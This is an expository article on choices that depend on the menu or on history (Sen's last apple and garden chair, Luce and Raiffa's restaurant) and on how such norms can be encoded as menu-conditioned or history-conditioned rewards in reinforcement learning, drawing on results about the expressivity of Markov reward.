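# Rewards conditioned on the option set or the history: encoding menu-dependent choice

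## Choices that depend on what else was on offer

A reward function describes an agent's goals by assigning numbers to the results it can bring about, with higher numbers for results the agent favours more. Economists use the same kind of function and call it utility. Engineers use reward functions to train AI systems by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out actions and shifts towards those that earn more reward. The simplest reward functions assume that a result is worth the same whatever else the agent could have had and whatever happened before. Many sensible choices violate this assumption. A guest leaves the last apple in the bowl but would take one if there were two. Someone who has promised a seat to a friend passes over a seat she would otherwise take. Economists have argued about cases like the apple since the 1950s, and anyone who wants an AI system to respect such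 norms has to find a way to express them as a reward.

### Basic terms

A menu, or option set, is the set of alternatives available at one choice. A choice function specifies which option or options are chosen from each menu. *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales* (Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler, 2002) uses choice functions that select exactly one option from each menu, as does the main example below. An outcome is the bare result of a choice, such as which room a traveller ends up in. An outcome reward r(x) is a number for outcome x that stays the same across all menus and histories. It yields a given choice function if, on every menu, the chosen option has a higher number than each of the others.

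In AI, a reward is usually part of a Markov decision process, a model of acting over time. The model consists of states, the actions available to the agent in each state, the probability that each action leads to each next state, and a reward. A policy gives the agent's action, or a probability for each action, in every state. A history, or trajectory, is the sequence of states and actions up to a given moment or over a whole episode. A Markov reward depends only on the current state and action, and possibly on the next state. It can still depend on more than an outcome reward can, because a designer can include the list of available options in the state.

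### The room-booking norm

Suppose an AI assistant books hotel rooms for a user travelling with colleagues. A small room is worth 1 to the user, a medium room 2 and a large room 3. The assistant follows a norm of not taking the largest room on offer when there is another. Within that limit, it books the best room it can.

| Menu | Room the assistant books | What an outcome reward would need |
|---|---|---|
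| small, medium | small | r(small) > r(medium) |
| small, large | small | r(small) > r(large) |
| medium, large | medium | r(medium) > r(large) |
| small, medium, large | medium | r(medium) > r(small) and r(medium) > r(large) |

No outcome reward yields these four choices, and the proof takes two lines:

1. The assistant books small from {small, medium}, so r(small) > r(medium).
2. It books medium from {small, medium, large}, so r(medium) > r(small), which contradicts line 1.

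The argument doesn't depend on the values 1, 2 and 3, so rescaling them doesn't help. Ties don't help either. Setting r(small) equal to r(medium) removes the contradiction, but the reward then lets the assistant book either room from {small, medium}, and one of those bookings breaks the norm.

The assistant's choices violate contraction consistency, which economists also call property alpha or Chernoff's condition. It requires that an option chosen from a menu also be chosen from any smaller menu that contains it. The assistant books medium when all three rooms are available. If the small room is removed, it still books medium, as the condition requires. If only the large room is removed, it switches to small although medium is still available, which violates the condition. *Norm-Constrained Choices* (Xu, 2007) describes the same pattern for a person who never takes the largest slice of cake.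 The person's choices look quite conventional as long as the largest slice is available, and they shift only when it is removed.

The norm also breaks a condition on going from small menus to large ones. If an option beats each rival in a pair, we would expect it to win when all the rivals appear together. The assistant chooses the small room over the medium one and over the large one, but it doesn't choose the small room when all three are available. Xu explains the reason using cake. With two slices, a modest person has to take the smaller one, but with three, they can skip the smallest and still be modest.

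Kalai and colleagues note that when an agent picks one option from every subset of a finite set, contraction consistency is both necessary and sufficient for a single ordering to explain all the choices. Any finite ordering can be converted into numbers, so an outcome reward can explain the choices exactly when they satisfy this condition. An observer who sees only some of the menus could easily miss a violation, though. The three two-room menus alone fit an outcome reward that ranks small above medium above large. Anyone who saw only those menus would conclude that the user likes cramped rooms and wrongly predict that the assistant books small when all three rooms are on offer.

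Economists studied rules like this well before anyone thought of giving them to software. Baigent and Gaertner (1996), in *Never Choose the Uniquely Largest*, characterise a chooser who takes the second largest item if one item is uniquely the largest, and otherwise takes one of the largest. Their rule covers a case that the room norm leaves open. If two rooms tie for largest, the assistant may take one of them. Xu's modesty rule differs when there is only one option, because the modest chooser then takes nothing. A booking assistant should presumably take the only room left, which is why the room norm includes the words "when there is another".

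### The last apple, the garden chair and the act of choosing

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen gave these examples their standard form. In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (Sen 1993), a person at a dinner table can take the last apple in the basket or nothing, and she takes nothing. If the basket had held two apples, she would have taken one. If x is taking nothing, y is taking the first apple and z is taking the second, she picks x from {x, y} and y from {x, y, z}, which is the same switch the assistant makes between small and medium. The room norm comes directly from a related case, in which a person learned as a child to "never pick the largest slice of cake".

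Sen argued that nobody can tell whether a choice function is consistent from the choices alone, without considering the objectives, values or norms behind them. He did not conclude that polite people are irrational. Whether a set of choices violates contraction consistency is a mathematical fact. Sen's argument bears on whether the violation is a fault, which depends on why the person chose as she did. For someone designing a reward, whether an outcome reward exists depends only on the mathematical fact, so no outcome reward fits the dinner guest's choices, however good the guest's reasons are.

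Sen's later paper *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997) gives the example of the garden chair. A guest arrives at a garden party and spots the most comfortable chair. She would be delighted if the host led her to it, but left to choose for herself, she takes a less comfortable one. The chairs and her opinion of the comfortable one are the same in both cases, and the only difference is who chooses.

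Sen describes such cases by distinguishing culmination outcomes from comprehensive outcomes. A culmination outcome is only the end result, such as a guest sitting in a particular chair. A comprehensive outcome also includes the process, particularly the act of choosing and who chose, so "sitting in the best chair because the host insisted" and "sitting in the best chair after making straight for it" are different outcomes. The guest ranks the first above sitting in a plain chair and the second below it. Sen argues that she is still maximising, but over comprehensive outcomes, and that the regularities assumed in textbook models of choice need to change accordingly.

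The room example goes the same way. If the hotel upgrades the user to the large room without the assistant asking, the assistant has taken nothing and the norm has no complaint. And "medium room, with a large one left for somebody else" is a different comprehensive outcome from "medium room, the largest there was". Once the two have separate descriptions they can have separate numbers, and the contradiction in the proof disappears. (The remedy is suspiciously easy, since with enough distinctions one could do the same for any behaviour whatever.)

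### Three sources of dependence

A choice can change with the menu for reasons other than the assistant's. The best-known example predates Sen's and comes from the decision theorists Luce and Raiffa in 1957. A restaurant customer sees steak and fish on the menu and orders fish. When the waiter returns to say that frog's legs and fried snails are also available, she switches to steak. She does not want snails, but she thinks that only good restaurants serve them and that steak is worth ordering only from a kitchen that knows how to cook it.

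Her tastes stay fixed, but her beliefs about the kitchen change. Suppose well-cooked steak is worth 10 to her, badly cooked steak 0, and fish 6 from any kitchen. If she puts the chance of a good kitchen at 40 per cent, steak has an expected worth of 4 and she orders fish. If the snails raise that chance to 90 per cent, steak has an expected worth of 9 and she orders steak. An ordinary reward on the meals she might actually eat, combined with ordinary expectations, produces both orders. Sen speaks of the epistemic value of a menu. *External Norms and Rationality of Choice* (Bossert and Suzumura, 2008) retells his example of a person who accepts tea at a distant acquaintance's home but stays away on hearing that cocaine is on offer too. That person always wanted to avoid having tea where people use cocaine, and learns from the longer menu that the invitation would mean doing so.

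In the examples of the last apple and the largest room, the menu itself makes the choice greedy or polite, whereas the diner choosing steak uses the menu only as evidence of the steak's quality. *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality* (Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu, 2009) offers a test for telling the two situations apart, namely whether one can state what the agent cares about without mentioning the menu. The quality of the steak can be described without mentioning snails. Whether a room is "not the largest room on offer" depends on the other rooms, so even an assistant that knew everything about the medium room would still need to see the rest of the list.

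The test also identifies cases unrelated to manners. In another of Luce and Raiffa's examples, which Bhattacharyya and colleagues retell, an arbitrator divides gains between two parties and considers how far each falls short of the most it could have had. If one party's best possible result is removed from the feasible set, the old settlement may leave that party with no shortfall while the other party's is unchanged. The arbitrator therefore chooses a different settlement, even though the old one is still available.

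Under a norm, the chooser's underlying ranking can also stay the same. Bossert and Suzumura represent a norm as a list of forbidden pairs, each made up of a menu and an option that may not be chosen from it. The room norm has four such pairs: medium from {small, medium}, and large from each of the three menus that offer it with at least one other room. Choosing the largest room that isn't forbidden reproduces all four of the assistant's bookings. The user still prefers larger rooms, and the menu affects only which rooms the assistant may book. The list of forbidden pairs would therefore still be needed even if the assistant knew everything about the rooms.

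Kalai and colleagues measure how far a choice function is from ordinary maximisation by counting the orderings needed to explain it, if each menu may have its own. The restaurant customer needs two however long the menu is, one for menus with frog's legs and one for menus without. A chooser who always takes the second best of N options needs log₂ N orderings, rounded up, which is two for the three rooms but ten for a thousand. These orderings do not resemble anything a polite person has in mind. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the count is a crude measure, but it does show that swapping in a second set of tastes is a poor description of the norm.

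A defender of contraction consistency might reply that economists intended it only for changes of menu that give no information about the options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Preferences* record this reply, along with a doubt about whether anyone can identify the cases where the condition should hold without relying on criteria of the same type. Even if someone could, the reply would answer the restaurant example but not the room example, because a large room on the list reveals nothing about the medium one, which is worth 2 either way.

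Choices alone do not always show which source is at work. Kalai and colleagues compare taking the second-largest slice of cake with ordering the second-cheapest wine on the list, a habit the economist Daniel McFadden has mentioned. Both choices follow the same formal rule, "take the second in order", but the cake eater worries about looking greedy, while the wine drinker may suspect that the cheapest bottle is undrinkable. If someone told both of them privately that every item was excellent, the wine drinker might well change his order, but the cake eater would have no reason to. Sen's point about external reasons matters in practice because a designer who mistakes a norm for a belief will expect better information to change the behavior.

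The remaining source is the past or the identity of the person choosing, either of which can change the choice while the menu stays the same. Suppose the assistant promised a colleague yesterday that it would leave her the medium room. Today it sees all three rooms and books the small one, though without the promise it would have booked the medium one. A choice function over menus cannot represent this because it assigns only one choice to {small, medium, large}, so the rule must also take the history as an input. The garden chair example is similar, except that the choice depends on who is choosing instead of on a promise.

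Some choices depend on both the menu and its history. Xu cites a 1988 example of Sen's in which a person reads the government newspaper when several papers are on sale, but refuses to read it once the government has banned the others. The person is protesting the ban, and might still buy the government paper if the others had sold out, even though the available options would be the same.

### Contraction consistency and the independence of irrelevant alternatives

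Kalai and colleagues call contraction consistency the "Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives", which often causes confusion because a different condition has the same name. In probabilistic choice, independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) means that the odds of an agent picking one option over another do not change when a third is added. Contraction consistency concerns which option the agent picks, rather than these odds.

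Suppose a chooser books small, medium and large rooms with probabilities proportional to 1, 2 and 3. It books medium two times in three from {small, medium} and one time in three from all three rooms. IIA still holds, because medium remains twice as likely as small. Now suppose an assistant follows the room norm nine times in ten. From {small, medium} it books small with probability 0.9, so the odds are nine to one in favour of small. From all three it books medium with probability 0.9 and each of the others with probability 0.05. This violates IIA by a wide margin, because the odds are now eighteen to one in favour of medium over small.

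A chooser's most likely choice can satisfy contraction consistency even when its choice probabilities violate IIA. For example, a chooser might always be most likely to book the largest room available, but book large over medium with odds of three to two when only those two are free and seven to two when a small room is also free. The change in odds violates IIA, but the most likely booking satisfies contraction consistency on every menu. The reverse cannot happen when every option has some chance of being chosen, because if the odds between each pair never change, the most likely option on a large menu is also the most likely on any smaller menu that contains it.

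In *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality*, Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues (2020) connect the deterministic and probabilistic ideas through Luce's choice axiom. This axiom is equivalent to IIA when every option has a positive probability, and it also covers rules that never pick certain options. They prove that the axiom holds if and only if two conditions are met. First, the options with a positive probability on each menu must satisfy the weak axiom of revealed preference, which says that an agent that chooses x and rejects y when both are available never chooses y from another menu that contains x. Second, the random choice among those options must follow a fixed rule of conditional probability from menu to menu. *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery* (2020) gives a matching characterisation, in which a rational choice rule determines which options have a positive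 probability and a function v on the options determines the odds among them.

An assistant that always follows the room norm fails the first requirement, because it chooses small over medium on one menu and medium over small on another. The assistant that slips one time in ten passes trivially, because it has some chance of booking any room on any menu. Its violation is only in how likely it is to book each room, so a check on which rooms it ever books would miss it.

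## Rewards that take the menu as an input

A menu-conditioned reward r(x, M) can fit the room norm, which no outcome reward can. It assigns a score to choosing option x from menu M, so the medium room can score lower than the small room on {small, medium} and higher than it on {small, medium, large}. The assistant then books the room with the highest score on the current menu.

### The equivalence with relabelled outcomes

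A menu-conditioned reward is an ordinary outcome reward on a longer list of outcomes. If we replace each room x with the pairs (x, M), one for every menu M that contains it, and set u((x, M)) = r(x, M), then u depends only on the outcome, because the outcome now includes the menu. Conversely, any outcome reward on the pairs gives a menu-conditioned reward on the rooms. A designer can therefore say that the reward depends on the menu, or that "medium room, from a list with nothing larger" is a separate outcome, and assign the same rewards either way. The pairs are Sen's comprehensive outcomes with the menu as the only added detail.

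Bhattacharyya and colleagues point out that after this relabelling no choice function can violate contraction consistency. Each pair (x, M) appears on only one menu, so no relabelled menu contains another and the condition never applies. Any list of bookings now fits a reward that gives 1 to the chosen room on each menu and 0 to the others. Bhattacharyya and colleagues see this as a drawback, because a condition that nothing can violate is no longer of interest.

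The list of pairs also grows quickly. Counting menus with a single room, N rooms give N × 2^(N−1) pairs, which is 12 for three rooms and more than ten million for twenty.

Sen's *Maximization and the Act of Choice* makes the preference relation, rather than a number, depend on the menu. "Small is better than medium, given {small, medium}" and "medium is better than small, given all three" then describe different relations, so they don't contradict. If the relation for each menu is a complete ordering, a designer can represent each relation with numbers, which gives r(x, M).

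The numbers also determine how the menus compare with one another, which the orderings leave open. Adding 100 to every entry for {small, medium} changes neither the ordering on that menu nor the booking, but it can give an agent a reason to manipulate the menu if its earlier actions affect which menu it will face. So a designer who starts from menu-indexed preferences still has to choose those comparisons.

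### When the state already records the menu

Ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms can use rewards of this kind without modification if the state determines the menu. If A(s) is the set of actions available in state s, the designer can set R(s, a) = r(a, A(s)). For example, if the assistant's state includes the list of free rooms, then "small and medium free" and "all three free" are different states, and the designer can attach a different reward to booking the medium room in each.

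But the state often leaves out the list. Boutilier, Cohen and colleagues (2018), in *Planning and Learning with Stochastic Action Sets*, describe online advertising systems in which the ads available for the same query from the same user can change because a campaign has expired or its budget is running low. *Reinforcement Learning When All Actions are Not Always Available* (2019) adds robots whose actuators fail and recommender systems whose products go out of stock. If the booking assistant's state records only the hotel and the date, while rooms sell out at random, R(s, medium) has the same value whichever other rooms are free, so it is an outcome reward again and fails for the same reason as before.

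The obvious fix is to include the set of available actions in the state. Boutilier and colleagues combine each original state s with each possible set A, and the agent can take only the actions in A when in that combined state. This gives a standard Markov decision process, but with m actions, there are up to 2^m combined states for each original state.

They avoid most of that difficulty because in their model the reward for an action doesn't depend on which other actions are available. They prove that some optimal policy is then a decision list, a fixed ranking of the actions for each original state from which the agent takes the highest-ranked available action. The proof works because the total value of an available action, including the rewards that follow it, is also the same whatever else is available.

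Menus still affect planning in their model. In their example, an agent can stay where it is or move to a second state, and either choice gives a reward of 1/2. In the second state, an action called Up gives a reward of 1 but is available only with probability p, while an action called Down gives 0 and is always available. Both return the agent to the start. An agent that ignores availability always moves, although staying is better whenever p is below 1/2. But the ranking of Up and Down never changes, because Up is better whenever it is available.

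When the reward depends on the menu, the combined states still form a Markov decision process and standard methods still apply, but the result about decision lists no longer holds. An agent that follows a fixed ranking always satisfies contraction consistency, so no decision list can reproduce the room norm. To encode the norm without storing a separate number for every menu, a designer needs a more compact way to write r(x, M).

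### A separate table for each menu

The most direct design is a lookup table with a number for every option on every menu. The four menus in the room example need nine numbers. A table can express any behaviour, and correcting an entry for one menu leaves the others unchanged. This may be good enough for a system that handles only a few menus.

Because the entries are independent, a table filled in for some menus can't be used to predict the right choice from a new one. Suppose the hotel opens a suite, larger than the large room and worth 4 to the user, and offers a menu of medium, large and suite. Under the norm, the assistant should choose the large room. But the table has no entries for this menu, and the values of the medium and large rooms on other menus don't carry over. The same problem arises with new combinations of familiar rooms. If someone has filled in the entries for the three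 two-room menus, the entries for the menu with all three rooms are still empty, and the assistant would act on whatever starting values the programmer gave them.

### A few orderings and a rule for choosing between them

A designer can save space by letting many menus share an ordering. Two orderings are enough for the three rooms:

- If the large room is free, rank medium first, then small, then large.
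- If it isn't, rank small first, then medium, then large.

The assistant books the highest-ranked room available. When the menu is {small, medium}, it uses the second ordering and books small. On the other three menus it uses the first ordering, so it books small from {small, large} and medium from the other two. This rule has the same form as the one about frog's legs in the restaurant example.

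Much of the model's predictive content comes from the rule that assigns an ordering to each menu. *Rationalization of indecisive choice behavior by majoritarian ballots* (2022) notes that if any ordering may apply to any menu, every choice function can be explained by giving each menu an ordering with the chosen item on top, so no observation could count against the model. With only the two room orderings and no rule, the model still predicts small from {small, large} and medium from {medium, large}, but it allows either small or medium from the other two menus, which are the two that reveal the norm.

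The design doesn't always save much, either. Kalai and colleagues prove that N − 1 orderings are enough for any choice function on N options. If b is an option that the agent doesn't choose from the full menu, we can write one ordering for each other option a, with a first and b second. When the agent chooses a from some menu, a's ordering explains the choice. When it chooses b, the menu must be missing at least one other option, and that option's ordering puts b above everything else on the menu. They also show that the share of choice functions that need fewer than N − 1 orderings shrinks towards zero as N grows, so a small family of orderings is enough only for behaviour with a lot of structure.

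The suite shows how badly the design can extend. Neither ordering ranks the suite, so someone has to add it. If it goes last in both, the assistant faced with medium, large and suite uses the first ordering, because the large room is free, and books medium. The norm calls for large. A construction in Kalai and colleagues' proof does give two orderings that work for all four rooms:

- If exactly one of the large room and the suite is free, rank medium first, then small, suite and large.
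- Otherwise, rank large first, then suite, small and medium.

When the suite is off the list, this scheme produces the same four bookings as the original one. But people would probably not guess the scheme from those bookings, and a fifth room would need another rule. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the restaurant explanation is appealing partly because it is simple to say which ordering applies, and they call for research on more structured forms.

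### A fixed value plus the option's place in the menu

A third design gives each option a fixed value and then adjusts it for the option's place in the menu. The adjustment depends on features such as whether the option is the largest of several, the last of its kind or the only one available. In general,

r(x, M) = v(x) + w₁f₁(x, M) + w₂f₂(x, M) + …

where v(x) is the fixed value, each feature f is 1 if it applies and 0 if it doesn't, and each weight w is the bonus or penalty for that feature. The room norm needs only one feature. The values stay at 1, 2 and 3, and a room loses 2.5 if it is the largest of several on the menu.

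| Menu | Small | Medium | Large | Room the assistant books |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| small, medium | 1 | 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 | not offered | small |
| small, large | 1 | not offered | 3 − 2.5 = 0.5 | small |
| medium, large | not offered | 2 | 3 − 2.5 = 0.5 | medium |
| small, medium, large | 1 | 2 | 3 − 2.5 = 0.5 | medium |

All four bookings follow the norm. For this to happen, the penalty has to be larger than the gap in value between the largest room and the best of the others. That gap is 1 on three of the menus but 2 on {small, large}. On that menu, a penalty of exactly 2 makes the small and large rooms tie at 1, so the assistant may book either, and with any smaller penalty it books the large room. A designer who set the penalty at 1.5 and tested only the other three menus would not see this error.

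For medium, large and suite, this reward gives 2, 3 and 1.5, so the assistant books the large room, as the norm requires. Predicting this choice requires the suite's size and its value to the user, but no example that includes a suite. The prediction is wrong for {small, suite}, where the suite's reward of 1.5 exceeds the small room's 1.

The design can extend to new menus because every room shares the same penalty. The most informative menu to test is the one with the widest gap in value. Suppose an observer knows the three values but not the penalty, and sees the assistant book small from {small, large}. The penalty must then be above 2, which is enough to predict the other three bookings. Seeing it book small from {small, medium} would show only that the penalty is above 1, which isn't enough to predict what it would book from {small, large}.

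Describing a person's choices can also take far fewer features than orderings. Kalai and colleagues consider someone who always takes the middle option on a list with an odd number of items, such as a voter who picks the median candidate on a left-right scale. With 10,000 options, describing this person's choices takes more than 9,400 orderings, whereas describing those of someone who always takes the second best takes 14. A reward that gives 1 to the middle option and 0 to the rest needs only one feature.

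The wording of a feature can change what the assistant chooses from an untried menu. Suppose the hotel offers one medium and two identical large rooms. Under Baigent and Gaertner's "uniquely largest" wording, neither large room gets the penalty, and the assistant books one of them. If "largest" means that nothing on the list is larger, both large rooms drop to 0.5 and the assistant books the medium room. The four original menus contain no ties, so both wordings fit them equally well. A penalty on the most expensive room would also fit them if larger rooms cost more.

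### Grouping menus by what the agent cares about

Bhattacharyya and colleagues offer a general framework for cases between an outcome reward and full relabelling. For each option x, the modeller sorts the menus containing x into classes. Two menus belong to the same class if choosing x from one is indistinguishable, by the agent's criterion, from choosing x from the other. The new outcome is x together with the class of the menu it was chosen from.

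The room norm depends only on whether a room is the largest of several. The small room never is, so it counts as one outcome. The medium and large rooms count as two each, which gives five outcomes instead of twelve pairs. The assistant's bookings then fit a single ordering, with "medium, not the largest of several" at the top, "small" next, and both "medium, the largest of several" and "large, the largest of several" below that. The fifth outcome, a large room with nothing else on offer, is never compared with another. The numbers in the table above are one way to represent this ordering.

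The framework reduces to an outcome reward if every menu containing an option falls into the same class, and to full relabelling, which fits any choices, if every menu has its own class. Groupings between these extremes can fail to fit some choices. Bhattacharyya and colleagues show that a single ordering fits the relabelled choices exactly when they satisfy the congruence axiom. Under this axiom, if a chain of choices reveals one outcome to be at least as good as another, no choice may reveal the second to be strictly better. Suppose an assistant booked medium from all three rooms but large from {medium, large}. Both menus offer "medium, not the largest of several" and "large, the largest of several", but the assistant chose the first outcome from one menu and the second from the other, so no ordering of the five outcomes fits.

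Classes alone predict less than a shared penalty does. If an observer sees the assistant turn down the large room when it is the largest, the observer can't infer from the classes alone whether the assistant would turn down the medium room when that is the largest, because the classes treat these as separate outcomes. A shared penalty links the two outcomes, so the first refusal is evidence about the second.

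Choices that are equally rude for different reasons also fall into different classes. Bhattacharyya and colleagues describe a guest who might take the only pear on a tray, or might take one of many pears after the hostess has mentioned that she grew the apples herself. Everyone might consider the two lapses equally bad, but they involve different features. A designer could still give them the same penalty.

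The framework handles menu-dependent information in much the same way, except that the classes now reflect the agent's beliefs. For the restaurant customer, two menus belong to the same class for steak if they give her the same expectations about its quality. Using the earlier figures, a designer could reproduce her orders with a reward of 4 for steak on the short menu and 9 on the menu with snails. But the reward would stay at 9 even after she had tasted the steak and found it badly cooked, a mistake that an ordinary reward on meals avoids.

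A norm can also forbid choices instead of penalizing them. Bossert and Suzumura's list of forbidden pairs works like a reward of minus infinity for each pair on it. Bhattacharyya and colleagues object that people sometimes break a norm when they want something badly enough. Their example is someone who loves mangoes, hasn't eaten one for five years and takes the only mango on the tray, although he would leave a single pear. Unlike a prohibition, a finite penalty allows for this. They add that forbidding options is an unnatural way to describe Luce and Raiffa's arbitrator, who weighs each party's shortfall without ruling out any settlement in advance. For a booking assistant, the choice between a prohibition and a finite penalty depends on whether the user wants the norm to hold whatever room is on offer or only when following it means giving up little.

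The two groups also disagree about what such models do to Sen's argument. Bossert and Suzumura present theirs as a bridge between his criticism and the standard theory of rational choice. Bhattacharyya and colleagues think the reformulations, including their own, leave his criticism as strong as before, because a modeller must already know which norms the agent cares about to sort the menus into sensible classes. They seem to be right, at least for the rooms. Whoever chose the feature "largest of several" already knew the norm, and the four bookings would have fitted "most expensive of several" equally well.

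## Rewards that take the history as an input

A menu-conditioned reward can fit the room norm, but it gives a booking the same value whether or not the booking breaks a promise. If the assistant has promised to leave the medium room for a colleague, booking it is wrong, but the promise doesn't change the menu M, so it doesn't change r(medium, M) either. The reward has to depend on the history to reflect the promise.

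### Sums of rewards and rewards on whole histories

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent receives a Markov reward at each step and tries to maximise the expected total, called the return:

G = R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …

Here s and a are the state and action at each step, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A trajectory-level reward f(h) assigns a single number to the whole history h. The history determines every term of the sum, so any sum of Markov rewards is also a trajectory-level reward. The promise example shows that some trajectory-level rewards can't be written as such a sum.

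Suppose there are only two decisions. Yesterday the assistant either made the promise or declined to. Today all three rooms are free, and it books the small or the medium one. Today's state lists the free rooms but nothing about yesterday. Let p and d be the rewards for promising and declining, and s and m the rewards for booking the small room and the medium room.

| Yesterday | Today | Acceptable? | Return |
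|---|---|---|---|
| promises | small | yes | p + γs |
| declines | medium | yes | d + γm |
| promises | medium | no | p + γm |
| declines | small | no | d + γs |

The last history is unacceptable because the user gives up a better room for nobody's benefit. Each acceptable history should have a higher return than each unacceptable one. But the returns of the acceptable pair add up to p + d + γ(s + m), and so do the returns of the unacceptable pair, so no choice of numbers works. A trajectory-level reward can separate the pairs by giving 1 to each acceptable history and 0 to the others.

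Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) use an abstract version of this example in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. Their version has two states and two actions, and the agent should choose each action in exactly one state. They compare this to the logical function XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true.

### Adding the promise to the state

The proof relies on today's state leaving out yesterday's promise. The usual fix, state augmentation, is to include in the state whatever the reward depends on. One bit, b, is enough here. It is 1 while a promise to leave the medium room free is in force, and 0 otherwise. With all three rooms free, the menu-conditioned reward gave 1 for small, 2 for medium and 0.5 for large. The designer can keep those numbers for b = 0 and cut the reward for medium to 0 for b = 1. The assistant then books medium if no promise is in force and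 small if one is. The reward is Markov again, on a slightly larger state.

The designer also has to decide how much reward to give for making a promise. If the reward is zero and there is no discounting, the assistant gets 2 by declining and 1 by promising, so it never promises anything. If the reward is 1, both acceptable histories total 2 and both unacceptable ones total 1.

The designer also needs rules that return the bit to 0 when the colleague books her room, releases the assistant from the promise, or cancels the trip. If one of these rules is missing, the assistant will keep taking small rooms because of a promise that no longer binds it.

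The bit must be an input to the agent as well as to the reward. If the assistant has no record of the user's promise, a designer who knows about it can still score the finished trip correctly, but the assistant sees the same state with and without the promise, so it can't book differently in the two cases.

One bit doubles the number of states, and twenty independent promises would multiply it by about a million, although automata can often store this kind of memory more compactly. A table of rewards for whole histories is still much larger. With 10 states and 4 actions, there are 40 state-action pairs at each step and 40⁵ = 102,400,000 possible histories of length five. The table needs a number for each history, while a Markov reward on the states with one added bit needs only 20 × 4 = 80 numbers. The environment may rule out many of the histories, but at length ten the count passes ten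 quadrillion. Abel and colleagues give this growth as a reason to doubt that general history-based rewards are a reasonable target for learning. A designer who knows that promises matter can avoid the problem by adding one bit, but this doesn't work if the designer knows only that something earlier matters.

### Which tasks a Markov reward can express

Abel and colleagues consider three ways of specifying a task in a given environment:

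1. a set of acceptable policies
2. a partial ordering of policies
3. a partial ordering of trajectories of a fixed length

They prove that for each type there are tasks that no Markov reward can express. The promise is an example of all three, because a deterministic policy picks one action for yesterday and one for today, so the four rows of the table are also the four policies. Another of their examples is an agent on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. If the state is only the agent's position, it doesn't show which way the agent set out.

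The result depends on whether the acceptable policies must all have equal returns or only higher returns than the unacceptable ones. Suppose the designer objects only to breaking a promise and accepts the other three rows. If those three must have equal returns, then p = d and s = m, so the broken promise earns the same return. If they only need higher returns than the broken promise, a Markov reward exists. With no discounting, the designer can set d and s to 1 and p and m to 0, so the broken promise earns 0 and every other row earns at least 1. But the assistant then earns the most by declining to promise and booking the small room anyway, and an assistant that maximised this reward would do that every time.

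Abel and colleagues give algorithms for all three types of task that find a suitable Markov reward or report that none exists, in time polynomial in the size of the problem. The algorithms translate the task into linear inequalities on the rewards, much like the ones for the promise. To test how common the failures are, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting, in small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, a Markov reward could express only some of the sets, and the share it could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. The experiment shows that the failures aren't confined to contrived cases, but the shares themselves mean little because random sets of policies are not a sample of what people want from an assistant.

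Using several rewards at once avoids some of these limits without adding memory. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that, for any set of deterministic policies, some multidimensional Markov reward characterises it. For the promise, one reward could be 1 for promising and −1 for booking small, and a second could be its negative. If the designer requires both undiscounted totals to be at least 0, only the two acceptable rows pass. However, the method is safe only for deterministic policies. If the requirement applied to averages, an assistant that broke its promise half the time and booked the small room without having made the promise the other half would pass, because it would average 0 on both rewards.

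Abel and colleagues give a second kind of counterexample, which a history-conditioned reward can't handle either. The designer prefers one policy to another although they differ only in what they do in a state the agent never reaches. In the hotel case, the designer might want an assistant that would keep a promise if it made one, even though it never has occasion to make one. Both policies produce the same histories, so any reward on histories scores them equally.

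### The axioms behind the reward hypothesis

The computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that any goal can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a reward. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out what a goal must be like for this to be true. They treat a goal as a preference between probability distributions over histories, and begin with the four axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility theory:

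- Completeness: of any two distributions, one is at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: mixing A and B with the same third distribution, in the same proportions, doesn't change which is preferred.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

A preference satisfies these if and only if some utility function u on histories represents it, with the utility of a distribution equal to its expected utility. Bowling and colleagues then turn u into a reward for each step. If the agent has experienced history h and then makes transition t, the reward is

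r(t; h) = u(h followed by t) − u(h).

When the agent adds up these rewards, each intermediate utility is added once and subtracted once, leaving the utility of the full history minus that of the empty one. So the reward hypothesis holds almost trivially if rewards may depend on the history. However, computing the reward can require remembering the entire history.

For a Markov reward, a fifth axiom is necessary, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference. Stated in terms of utility, it says that for each transition t there is a number γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that, for all A and B,

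u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)].

An earlier event may shrink or erase the difference between two continuations, but never reverse it. Utility takes the form u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h), a discounted sum of Markov rewards, if and only if all five axioms hold.

A promise can reverse the sign of a difference. Suppose A is booking medium and B is booking small. On their own, A is better, but after the promise B is better, so γ(t) would have to be negative. Bowling and colleagues trace the XOR example to the same axiom. They find another violation in an agent that dislikes variation in its total. The agent receives 0 or 1 at random, then chooses between 0 and 1. If its dislike is strong enough, it picks the number it didn't get the first time. Adding the first number to the state fixes this case as well.

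Other goals violate one or more of the first four axioms, and no reward on histories can represent them, however much of the history it uses. Bowling and colleagues show that maximising one expected total while keeping another above a limit can violate both independence and continuity.

In *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compare 17 ways of stating an objective by the orderings of policies that each can produce. Trajectory-level rewards, one of the 17, cover sums of Markov rewards by definition, along with formulas of temporal logic, which are true or false of a trajectory. They don't cover formalisms that score the policy itself, for example by adding a bonus that depends on its action probabilities. Subramani and colleagues prove that five of the 17, including the one that adds this bonus, can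 each express a task that the other four can't. They suspect that none of the most expressive formalisms is tractable to optimise in general, and they describe arbitrary functions of trajectories as generally intractable.

Their comparison covers only policies that choose based on the current state. If the state doesn't record an assistant's promise, the comparison leaves out policies that keep it.

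### Why a history may still leave out the menu

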